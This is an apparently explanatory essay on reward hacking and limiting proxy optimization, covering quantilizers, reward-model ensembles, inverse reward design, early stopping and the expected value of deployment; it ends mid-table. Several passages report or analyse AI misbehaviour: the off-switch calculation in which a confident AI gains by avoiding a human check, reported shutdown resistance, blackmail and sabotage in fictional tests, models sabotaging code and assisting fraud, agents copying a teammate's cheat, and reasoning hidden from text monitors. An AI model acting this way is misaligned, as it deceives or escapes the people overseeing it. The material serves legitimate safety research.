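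Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy can also remove a quantilizer's benefit. Kwa and colleagues study a system that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among base-policy outputs above some proxy score. Under slightly stronger assumptions, including independence, heavy-tailed errors make the system's average true utility fall back to the base policy's as the required score rises. The 1/*q* limit on harm still holds.

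To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, they used two open ones to score 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Most results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

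This is fairly good evidence that heavy tails weren't a problem for those two models, but it's only weak evidence about an AI rewarded with profits or views, which are often heavy-tailed in ordinary life. Even with heavy tails, the theorem proves only that bad policies exist, and which policy the system learns depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think the worst case is unlikely with an ordinary penalty on KL divergence but likely if developers hold the divergence at a fixed value. The system can then raise its score with the least added divergence by making rare hacks more extreme, and it can offset that divergence by letting the quality of its other outputs slip.

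One remedy is to cap the score of each output. If no output can score more than 10, an error of 1,000 raises a score no more than an error of 10 does. Capping only the average score doesn't work, because a few outputs with extreme scores can bring the average close to the cap and leave nothing to gain from real quality.

### Setting the limit from a correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in ordinary behavior. They call a proxy correlated if it correlates positively with true reward in the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They say reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy gives less true reward than the base policy does.

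They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and the stronger the correlation, the less the developer has to hold the system back. One bound of this kind is easy to derive. Measure quality and proxy score in standard deviations under the base policy, and let *r* be their correlation:

change in quality ≥ *r* × (change in proxy score) − √(1 − *r*²) × √χ²

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The first term is the part of quality that varies with the proxy. The rest of quality has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). A policy at divergence χ² can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations, and in the worst case the rest of quality falls by that full amount.

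For Gans's example, with *r* = 0.88, the bound works surprisingly well (both columns are back on the original quality scale):

| Answers sampled (*n*) | Guaranteed change in average quality | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least +0.03 | +0.07 |
| 5 | at least +0.05 | +0.10 |
| 10 | at least +0.03 | +0.07 |
| 20 | at least −0.03 | −0.01 |
| 100 | at least −0.29 | −0.28 |

The guarantee is best at *n* = 5, and actual quality is best at *n* = 4. A developer could therefore choose a nearly ideal limit without judging any optimized answers. This partly answers the question the Goldilocks theorem leaves open.

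*r* is hard to measure. A developer who has people judge 50 ordinary answers has a 36 percent chance of seeing no example of C. If that happens, the sample contains only A and B, which give a correlation of exactly 1, and the formula then sets no limit on optimization. This mistake is more likely when the hack is rarer.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes to the usual KL penalty. One is to use chi-squared divergence, which penalizes policies much more heavily for making rare events common. In the heavy-tail table, it stays at 100 while KL divergence falls almost to zero. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because errors can have even heavier tails. If the chance of an error larger than *t* were 1/*t*^1.5, the chi-squared divergence in the last row would be only 0.1.

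The other change is to compare how often the two policies reach each situation, as well as how they act once there. A driver who turns the wheel slightly at the wrong moment acts almost like a normal driver but ends up in a ditch. The penalty for this would be very small if it compared only actions, but larger if it also compared situations. To estimate the divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to tell the two policies' behavior apart.

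They tested these penalties in traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations and on a language model trained with human feedback. Penalizing differences in the situations reached gave better true reward in every test. In some, they found it hard to tune a penalty on actions to prevent reward hacking while still allowing real improvement. Chi-squared penalties often gave higher true reward than KL penalties and depended less on the exact penalty weight. This lower sensitivity is useful because a developer who can't see true reward will probably get the weight somewhat wrong.

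### Stopping early

Developers can also keep the same objective and stop training before further optimization does harm. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their geometric model, in which optimization follows a path through a solid with flat faces. To apply the rule, developers need an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward.

The path starts in the proxy's direction, where each unit of distance brings the largest possible gain in proxy reward. Each time the path reaches a new face, it turns and the gain per unit shrinks. The rule is to stop when the gain per unit falls below sin θ times its largest possible value.

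If θ is 30 degrees, for example, training stops when the gain has fallen to half of its largest value, at which point the path has turned 60 degrees away from the proxy's direction. A true reward 30 degrees from the proxy on the opposite side is then at right angles to the path, and starts to fall if the path turns any further. Stopping here is safe for every true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy.

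In the same small worlds where true reward had fallen in 19.3 percent of cases, the early-stopping rule prevented every fall. But it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. In about four fifths of cases, true reward would not have fallen anyway, so stopping early could only reduce it or leave it unchanged. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

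Setting θ too high only makes training stop earlier than necessary, but setting it too low can give a result as bad as having no limit. Developers could estimate θ by having experts judge some outcomes, but this has the same weakness as estimating a correlation, since the sample may not include the outcomes the proxy gets badly wrong. The rule also requires knowing how often a policy takes each action in each situation, which is hard to estimate in a large environment.

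Neth discusses a simpler rule called "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and let the system optimize it until things start getting worse. Then they stop, look for a better proxy and repeat. They only need to notice whether true utility is going up or down, not measure it. The rule doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since things may get worse from the first step.

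Neth raises several objections to it. If true utility depends on things nobody can measure, people may not be able to tell whether it is rising or falling. The effects of optimization may also be delayed. In the example of happiness and beauty, true utility rises from 6 to a peak of 6.58 before the AI starts trading beauty away. If people notice only after one unit of beauty is gone, true utility has already fallen back to 6, and after two units it is 5.17. Stopping at that point prevents further loss but doesn't restore the lost beauty.

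People might also misjudge when to stop, because true utility can change for reasons unrelated to the AI. It can fall because of a natural disaster while the AI is doing some good, or rise while the AI is doing harm. Institutions may have legal or other reasons to continue with a failing measure. An AI might also resist being switched off, though Neth thinks preventing this is probably easier than building a perfect proxy.

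The rule seems reasonable for a bus network, where harm comes gradually and the city can restore a route. It is a poor safeguard for the power grid, because once the agent has loosened the sensor limits, nothing visibly gets worse until the blackout.

### Penalties on side effects

A penalty on side effects, also called an impact penalty, limits how much the AI changes the world. The AI's score is its reward for the task minus a multiple of the difference between what happens and what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. With this penalty, designers don't have to list everything people value. A robot sent for coffee would avoid breaking a vase because breaking things is a change, even if nobody mentioned vases. Designers could start with a very heavy penalty and reduce it step by step until the robot did something useful.

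Many alignment researchers have been pessimistic about this idea, partly because it is hard to define the size of a change. The power-grid agent changes a few numbers in a file, and on most days the grid runs almost as before, so a measure of visible differences would miss the lost safety margin. A better measure would count the loss of protection against rare faults, but it would require the AI to predict the effects of its actions well, which a weak system may not be able to do. The most valuable tasks are also meant to cause large changes. A cure for cancer would affect millions of lives, and a penalty strict enough to rule out every large accident might rule out the cure as well.

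Another objection is that the penalty might prevent a sudden, enormous accident but not a gradual failure, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems and understand less of what is happening. Each step might be small, and people might approve every one. In a world that is already changing fast, the harmful actions needn't have a larger impact than the intended ones.

Impact penalties make the most sense if people can build very powerful AI, don't yet know how to align it, and have agreed not to transform the world in the meantime. The main danger would then be transforming it by accident. That situation is possible, but it depends on an agreement that impact penalties don't help create.

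### The cost of a limit and the pressure to remove it

Marklund and colleagues note that limiting what a system can do also limits the value it can produce, and they call reducing risk without losing that value an important open problem. The loss can be large, because the quantilizer's guarantee limits the chance of good actions as well as bad ones. Suppose one in a million plans from the base policy would cure a disease, and another one in a million would cause a disaster. With *q* = 0.001, the disaster has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance, and so does the cure. To give the cure an even chance, 1/*q* would have to be at least 500,000, and the guarantee would then allow the disaster an even chance too.

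Limited optimization therefore works best for tasks that people already do well some of the time. If one in ten of a programmer's drafts is excellent, a system can find an excellent one while staying close to what the programmer would write. But if nobody knows how to solve a problem, there may be no good solution near the base policy. The hope for advanced AI is largely that it will solve such problems, but for these a strict limit mostly replaces a chance of disaster with a high chance of achieving nothing.

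Even developers who accept this tradeoff may find it hard to keep to the limit, because the proxy score is what they can see and it usually improves when they relax the limit. In Gans's example, going from 4 samples to 100 raises the average score from 0.61 to 0.64 while average quality falls from 0.84 to 0.47, so a manager who compared the two versions by score would choose the worse one.

Repeated training can also weaken a limit on optimization without anyone deciding to drop it. Suppose a developer uses best-of-4 sampling, trains a new model to imitate the selected answers, and makes that model the next base policy. If the imitation is perfect, a second round of best-of-4 is equivalent to choosing the best of 16 original answers, and a third round to the best of 64. Average quality is 0.84 after the first round, 0.76 after the second and 0.54 after the third, even though each round stays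 within the same modest best-of-4 limit. To prevent this, the developer has to measure the distance from the original model in every round.

As another precaution, Gans's analysis suggests leaving the base model alone and selecting among its answers when people use it. If the limit turns out to be wrong, the developer can then change *n* immediately, whereas undoing a change made in training means going back to an earlier model. But sampling many answers to every question is slow and expensive, so developers have a commercial reason to move the selection into training.

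Competition makes it harder to limit optimization, because a limit takes computing and development time and reduces performance. A developer who drops the limit may gain an advantage over those who keep it, at least until something goes wrong. If one unlimited system could cause a catastrophe, every developer has to keep the limit to prevent it. If five developers each have a 90 percent chance of keeping it and decide independently, the chance that all five keep it is about 59 percent.

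## Can the proxy be improved without specifying human values in full?

Limiting how hard an AI optimizes a proxy leaves the proxy's errors in place. Developers can also try to correct those errors, but they will never find them all, so it helps to know which do the most damage.

### Errors that do no harm

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it ranks outputs in the right order, counting every wrong ranking equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that wrong scores can have very different effects in policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplest setup, training pushes an output's probability up if its score is above the average for the language model's current outputs, and down if it is below. The strength of the push is the output's current probability times the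 gap between its score and that average.

Scoring a bad answer too high therefore does little harm if the score is still below average. If the average is 0.5 and a terrible answer scores 0.2 instead of 0, training still makes that answer less likely.

A wrong score also does little harm if the model almost never produces the output. Suppose two bad answers both score far above average, but the model gives one once in 100 tries and the other once in a million. The push on the rarer answer starts out 10,000 times weaker. That answer takes roughly 10,000 times as long to become common, and training will probably end first. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors have little effect even when every update takes all possible outputs into account, so rare sampling isn't the only reason.

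This weakens the argument that a single error can ruin a proxy. The catastrophic railway proxy gives its top score to a crash, but that score would barely affect policy-gradient training if, at the start of training, the agent almost never set the switches in a way that caused one.

However, this protection can wear off as training continues. In the theorem, the longer training runs, the rarer the wrongly scored outputs must be at the start, and the required rarity grows exponentially. Suppose the wrong scores are off by at most 1, and developers want them to change the probability of any set of outputs by at most one percentage point. With the simplest choice of the other quantities, the wrongly scored outputs can have a total starting probability of about one in a million for one unit of training time, but only one in 24 billion for two units. The guarantee is conservative, so real harm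 may start much later.

Stronger search can remove the protection entirely. Best-of-*n* sampling keeps the highest-scoring answer, however rare it is. A top-scoring exploit that appears once in a million answers is selected 0.01 percent of the time with 100 samples, but 63 percent of the time with a million. A planner that can work out which action scores highest can find the exploit without relying on chance.

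Rarity also depends on the situation. In Vaid's experiments, few agents cheated alone, but nearly all did after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed.

Some errors in the proxy even help the model learn the best answer. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best answer scores 1, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and all the others score −1. If the model gives the best answer 0.1 percent of the time and the mediocre one 10 percent, training pushes it toward the mediocre answer about 90 times as strongly as toward the best one. The model then settles on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the model moves straight toward the best one.

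The same thing can happen in real training. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model on requests with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it met both constraints could teach it both. But a model that almost never meets both learns little from an all-or-nothing reward, so partial credit can be useful early on.

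They also built a test of reward models that ignores wrong rankings when the worse answers still score below the model's average. Across four language models and 13 reward models, it usually predicted the results of training better than the standard test did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Developers therefore know roughly which errors to look for (high scores for bad outputs that the system can reach), but they still can't reliably tell which of two reward models will work better.

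### Replacing the proxy as conditions change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy repeatedly. At each step, designers estimate each feature's sensitivity, which is how much true utility would rise per unit of resources spent on it. The next proxy contains only the most and least sensitive features, and the AI must keep all the others fixed. The AI then moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most.

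Their recommender system shows how this works. Because the squares of its four features can add up to at most 100, the smallest feature is always the most sensitive. Suppose the system starts with a lot of revenue and little well-being:

| Proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Revenue + well-being | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
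| Revenue + engagement | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| Diversity + well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Three simple proxies lead to the best feasible state, but none would be safe on its own. If the AI could change the other features during the first step, it would reduce engagement and diversity to zero, and true utility would fall to about 14.1.

Neth objects that the method assumes designers don't have the problem that leads them to use proxies. They must be able to measure every feature, since any of them may enter the proxy at some point. To calculate the sensitivities, they must also measure true utility, and they must keep the remaining features constant. The proof also relies on compactness, a condition Neth considers too strong.

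In the example, keeping the other features fixed matters most. As long as they stay fixed and the proxy weights its own two features correctly, the AI can't lower true utility, and choosing the wrong pair only wastes a step. But designers can't keep well-being fixed if they can't measure it.

### Using several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. An output then gets a high reward only if all the models score it highly, which helps if they make different mistakes.

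Suppose there are 100 bad states, as in the railway calculation, and each reward model gives each of them a random score between 0 and 1. Every model correctly gives the best good state 0.9. If the agent ranks each state by the lowest score any model gives it, it will choose a bad state only if every model scores that state above 0.9.

| Reward models | Chance that a bad state wins, independent errors | Chance if all models make the same errors |
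|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 10% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 0.1% | over 99.99% |

A single shared error can undo most of the benefit. If five models make independent errors on 99 of the 100 bad states but all give the last one the same random score, the chance that a bad state wins rises back to 10 percent.

Coste and colleagues tested the idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold model in place of people. Combining reward models almost eliminated overoptimization in best-of-*n* sampling. In reinforcement learning, combining them reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

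*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) later found that combinations worked better when the models had gone through separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Some reward hacking remained because all the models made similar errors, as one would expect when they learn from the same human judgments. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, every model will learn to score them higher. Neth adds that a set of proxies can still miss a feature that nobody can measure.

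### Treating the objective as a clue

In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the AI treats its stated objective as evidence about what the designers want. It considers which true objectives would have led sensible designers to choose this proxy for the situations they had in mind. In the paper's example, designers write an objective for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and never think about lava. The objective would have been equally reasonable whether they hated lava or didn't mind it. The robot therefore can't infer from the objective whether lava is bad, so a cautious robot goes around it.

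The same reasoning could help with the city's bus network. Suppose the AI thinks the city is equally likely to care only about passengers' ratings or about service for all residents. The planners chose ratings with the existing routes in mind. On those routes, ratings reflect both goals about equally well, so the planners' choice doesn't change the odds. Cutting an unpopular route would be worth +2 if only ratings matter and −10 if service for all residents matters. The average is −4, so the AI keeps the route.

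The result depends on the AI's starting assumptions. If it gave the second possibility only a 10 percent chance, the average would be +0.8 and it would cut the route. If the second possibility weren't on its list, its calculation would include no risk. Designers must therefore make sure that something close to the true objective is among the candidates, though they don't have to know the true objective itself. Neth doubts that having an AI learn people's preferences is any easier than building a good proxy.

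Caution also limits what a system can do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds, where going around the lava is easy. A system meant to cure diseases or design new technology will constantly meet situations its designers never pictured, and if it avoids them all, it will achieve very little.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Developers can score an AI on the outcomes it produces or directly on its actions, as they do when they train it to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues prove their information bound for objectives that score outcomes, which must give sensible scores to every state the AI might bring about, including states nobody has imagined. A reviewer who judges actions needs to assess only what the AI proposes to do next. In the power-grid example, an engineer wouldn't need a formula for the safety of the whole grid to reject a change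 that loosens the sensor limits.

The engineer still has to see why the change is dangerous, and a series of small steps can hide the danger. If the engineer approves 50 requests in a row to loosen a limit by 1 percent, the limit ends up 64 percent looser. If a reward model replaces the engineer, the AI can also look for actions that the model overrates.

Judging actions also gives up some of what the AI could discover. In a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Expert commentators at first thought the move might be a mistake. A program trained only to play moves that experts approve of would probably not have played it. AlphaGo could learn such moves because winning at Go is easy to define, unlike a good outcome for humanity.

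Judging actions therefore makes most sense where experts can foresee the consequences and missing a discovery would do little harm, as in routine power grid maintenance. For research that nobody knows how to do, reviewers would have to either approve steps they don't understand or reject many of the best ones.

### Correcting the system after deployment

The information bound also assumes that designers fix the objective before the AI learns about its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective while the AI is in use. People could give feedback on what they see the AI do, the AI could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn from its surroundings what people want. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such updates would prevent a catastrophe.

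Being able to correct an AI's objective after release gives people more than one chance to get it right, as repeated training runs do before release. Suppose each objective, including every replacement, has a 50 percent chance of being good enough. If people always catch 90 percent of the bad ones in time, the chance of ending with a good one is 91 percent. If they catch 90 percent in the first round, 60 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and none after that, the chance falls to 80 percent. Correction could become harder as the system gets more capable, or as people come to depend on it.

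People may also find it harder to notice problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If less of a model's reasoning appears in its text, people who monitor only the text will miss more. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to monitor models' internal activity directly.

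Correction can also come too late. Replacing the power-grid agent's objective after a catastrophic blackout doesn't undo the blackout.

Finally, the AI has to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), also by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives one reason it might. Suppose an AI aims to give people what they want, and estimates that a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to them and a 40 percent chance of −10. Going ahead is worth +2 on average. If the AI first lets someone who can recognize a bad plan stop it, the average rises to +6, so the AI serves its aim better by allowing the check.

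An AI that is more confident in its plan may not wait for a person to check it. If it is 95 percent sure the plan is good, it expects +9 from going ahead. Letting a person who misjudges 10 percent of plans check it first would reduce that to +8.5, so the AI expects to do better by avoiding the check. An AI that doesn't care what people want has even less reason to wait. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

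### Teaching reasons and principles

Developers can also try to use what language models already know about human values by training a model on explanations of good behavior, not just examples or scores. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their main tests put a model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

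The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI resisted the temptation. Misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. The results were even worse when they chose the training examples with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training, probably because that model scored such situations poorly. They then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged open reasoning about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. This reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with more data.

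Another set of examples looked very different from the tests. In each one, a user faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This set worked as well as the best test-like examples with only one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of misbehavior. The results depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no special training.

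In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In further tests, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training a model on situations close to the test can make it look safer than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

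In December 2026, Lindsey was less encouraging, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that narrow training generalizes poorly and who chose their case study to highlight methods that had generalized surprisingly well. Lindsey's statement probably better predicts how an untried method will do, but the experiments show that much better results are possible.

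Newer models still fail in other situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, among other failures. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewards hacking. So developers who teach good principles still need rewards that don't contradict those principles.

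### How much each remedy assumes

The remedies differ in how well researchers have tested them and in how much of the original problem people must already have solved.

| Remedy | Best support so far | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing only harmful errors | Somewhat better predictions of which reward model will work | Knowing which outputs the system can reach |
| Changing the proxy | A proof | Measuring true utility and keeping other features fixed |
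| Several reward models | Large gains in laboratory tests with a gold model | Models that make different mistakes |
| Inverse reward design | Success in small simulated worlds | A list of candidates that includes something close to the true objective |
| Judging actions | Avoids having to score every possible outcome | Reviewers who can foresee consequences |
| Correction after deployment | Favorable odds when people catch most failures | Failures that people can see and undo, and an AI that accepts correction |
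| Training on reasons | Misbehavior cut from 22 to about 1 percent in fictional tests | Good principles that the model applies in new situations |

Changing the proxy has the most potential because it leads to the best feasible state, but it requires so much knowledge of true utility that anyone who had it would hardly need a proxy. Training on reasons and combining reward models require much less of this knowledge and have the best experimental support, so they are the most practical choices for a developer today. However, the evidence for them comes from systems whose failures people could still recognize.

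Combining remedies helps most when they fail for different reasons. In the power grid example, reviewers and reward models might both miss the safety margin if neither the reviewers' instructions nor the models' training data showed that it matters. Adding an engineer who knows the grid but didn't help write the objective would help more than adding another reward model trained on the same judgments.

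## Can a higher chance of success still make the expected outcome worse?

Combining reward models or training on reasons may raise the chance that a simple proxy succeeds. Whether people should then deploy the system also depends on how good success would be, how bad failure would be, and what would happen if they didn't deploy it.

Let *G* be the average value of the outcome if the measure succeeds, *F* the average value if it fails, and *S* the value of holding back. If the chance of success is *p*, deploying is worth *pG* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average. This exceeds *S* when *p*(*G* − *F*) is greater than *S* − *F*, so people should deploy only if

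*p* > (*S* − *F*)/(*G* − *F*)

The rule assumes that holding back is worse than success but better than failure. *G* and *F* also depend on the success threshold. With *G* = 100 and *S* = 60, the required chance rises quickly as failure gets worse:

| Value of failure (*F*) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20% |
| 0 | 60% |
| −100 | 80% |
| −1,000 | 96% |

*F* is an average, so a rare disaster can determine it. If 99 out of 100 failures are worth 0 and the other is worth −10,000, *F* is −100 and the bar is 80 percent.

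The city with the bus network put its chance of success at about 63 percent. Suppose a successful AI is worth 100 and the current planners are worth 90. If the city can quickly restore any route the AI cuts, failure might be worth 80, and a 50 percent chance of success is enough for the AI to match the planners on average. If failure is worth only 50, the AI needs an 80 percent chance to match them, so the city should keep its planners.

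Now suppose a remedy raises the chance of success from 50 to 65 percent but lowers *F* from 0 to −100. The expected value of deploying falls from 50 to 30. The extra successes add 15, but the remaining 35 percent chance of failure, with each failure now 100 worse, subtracts 35. The remedy would have to raise the chance of success to 75 percent to keep the expected value at 50.

### Near misses

A remedy could have this effect by making the AI's objective almost right. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, calls this a near miss. An AI built to fill the universe with happy people might fill it with miserable ones if its description of a good life contains a serious mistake, whereas an AI that maximizes paperclips has no reason to create people for their own sake.

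*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes how some people in Victorian London opposed anesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that learned human values from the historical record might give such views too much weight.

Even a perfect description of human values carries a risk. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* points out that a single flipped sign would make an AI with such a description minimize everything people care about. Anyone who wanted to extort the AI could also use the description to find the worst possible threat. The proposed alternative is to build early systems that don't represent human values in full. For example, people labeling outcomes could give death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label. One commenter objected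 that such an AI would have no preference between the two if it had to cause one of them.

If near misses are bad enough, some alignment work could be worse than none. In this invented example, a good outcome is worth 100, an AI with unrelated goals 0 and a near miss −1,000:

| Alignment work | Good outcome | Unrelated goals | Near miss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
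| A little | 10% | 85% | 5% | −40 |
| Much more | 60% | 38% | 2% | 40 |
| Nearly complete | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 94 |

Nobody knows the real percentages, and there are reasons to doubt that near misses are this common. Arbital describes fates worse than extinction as a much smaller target than extinction, so most mistakes should miss them. Gloor notes that an AI with unrelated goals might also cause suffering, because it might run worker programs that can feel pain. The value of −1,000 is partly an ethical judgment. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would choose a lower number than people who consider extinction the worst outcome.

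A more ordinary danger is that an AI good at following instructions will also follow harmful ones. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that, for this reason, some current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

### Making failure less bad

*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* describes Caspar Oesterheld's proposal to guard against near misses with a backup objective. If the main objective fails, the AI switches to a simpler, more cautious one meant to prevent the worst outcomes. Designers would write both into a single conditional objective, so that the AI has less reason to resist the switch.

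In the example with a 65 percent chance of success and *F* = −100, suppose a backup takes over in 80 percent of failures and raises their value to 0. The average failure is then worth −20, and the expected value of deploying rises from 30 to 58. But if the backup also takes over by mistake in 10 percent of successes and reduces their value to 0, the expected value drops to 51.5.

The backup therefore needs a reliable test for failure, which Gloor identifies as one of the main difficulties. If designers could recognize every failure, they could correct the main objective instead. The backup's goal also matters. Sotala and Gloor warn that if the goal is to reduce suffering, rival AIs could try to control the backup by threatening to create suffering.

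Other proposals try to make a misaligned AI less dangerous without detecting the misalignment. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests making AIs risk-averse, so that they prefer a modest, guaranteed payment for cooperating to a gamble on taking over. For example, if an AI values resources by their square root, a 50 percent chance of getting all of them is worth the same to it as a guaranteed quarter of them. *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025) describes early experiments on training language models to fail less severely if they turn out to be misaligned.

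Such measures can justify deployment even if they don't change the chance of success. At a 50 percent chance, raising *F* from 0 to 40 raises the expected value from 50 to 70, which is more than the 60 from holding back.

### Safety that postpones failure

A safety measure can also make failure worse by delaying it. In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

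1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask which premise readers would give up.

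A small model shows how much the expected outcome depends on the quality of the safety measures. Suppose the damage from a failure starts at 1 and doubles every year for ten years, after which the danger is over. Suppose also that the first failure ends AI development.

| Chance of failure each year | Chance of failure within ten years | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 30% | 97% | 21 |
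| 10% | 65% | 45 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 |

Reducing the yearly chance of failure from 50 to 10 percent multiplies the expected damage by nine in this model, because it mostly replaces small early failures with large late ones. Reducing it to 0.1 percent leaves the world safer than it was at 50 percent. So safety measures can do harm in this model unless they are very good.

Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. All safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can get. Near-perfect safety also requires precision, while a powerful system can do great damage even by acting at random. Even if safety usually stays ahead of the danger, a temporary lapse can cause a disaster, and a later lapse does more damage. These are good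 reasons to doubt that anyone will reach the bottom row of the table soon, but they don't make failure certain.

The assumption that the first failure ends development matters just as much. If development continues after each failure, the expected total damage is about 512 with a 50 percent yearly chance of failure, 102 with 10 percent and 10 with 1 percent, so every improvement in safety helps. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously right if the other attacks will happen anyway. They answer that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

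A small AI disaster might likewise persuade people to stop or slow down. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 didn't stop AI development, although it was far less serious than the failures the argument considers. The case for letting a small disaster happen also requires confidence that it will stay small.

The argument compares climbing with chalk to climbing without it, but the climber could also climb down. Someone who is sure that AI will fail has a better reason to stop building it than to remove its safeguards, and Cappelen and colleagues list bans on some AI research as a possible implication. They also accept that the argument doesn't apply to some safety measures. Handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she fell, so even a fall from higher up might do less harm. A backup objective that limits damage would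 be more like the handles than the chalk.

### False confidence

Sometimes a remedy does improve the system, but people overestimate by how much. Suppose *G* = 100, *S* = 60 and *F* = −100, so the bar is 80 percent. Developers correctly estimate a 60 percent chance of success and hold back. A partial fix then raises the true chance to 70 percent, but they believe it is 85 percent and deploy. The expected outcome falls from 60 to 40, even though the system is safer than before.

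*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that seatbelts and similar safety features can also lead operators to take more risks. If a fix halves an AI's failure rate from 2 to 1 percent and companies then use the AI in five times as many places, they should expect 2.5 times as many failures. Wider use also brings more of the AI's benefits, so it isn't necessarily a mistake, but companies should count the extra failures when deciding on it.

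External safeguards can hide how a system behaves. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* reports that in a 2026 experiment, the language model Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions in 82 percent of cases, but the actions took effect in only 41 percent of cases. A tester who counted only the completed actions would miss half of the attempts and would be badly surprised if the safeguard failed.

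A safeguard in one place can also reduce effort elsewhere. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model one company that creates a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In a simple version, each unit of safety in the final product earns 2 units of revenue, which the companies share equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

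| Rule | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
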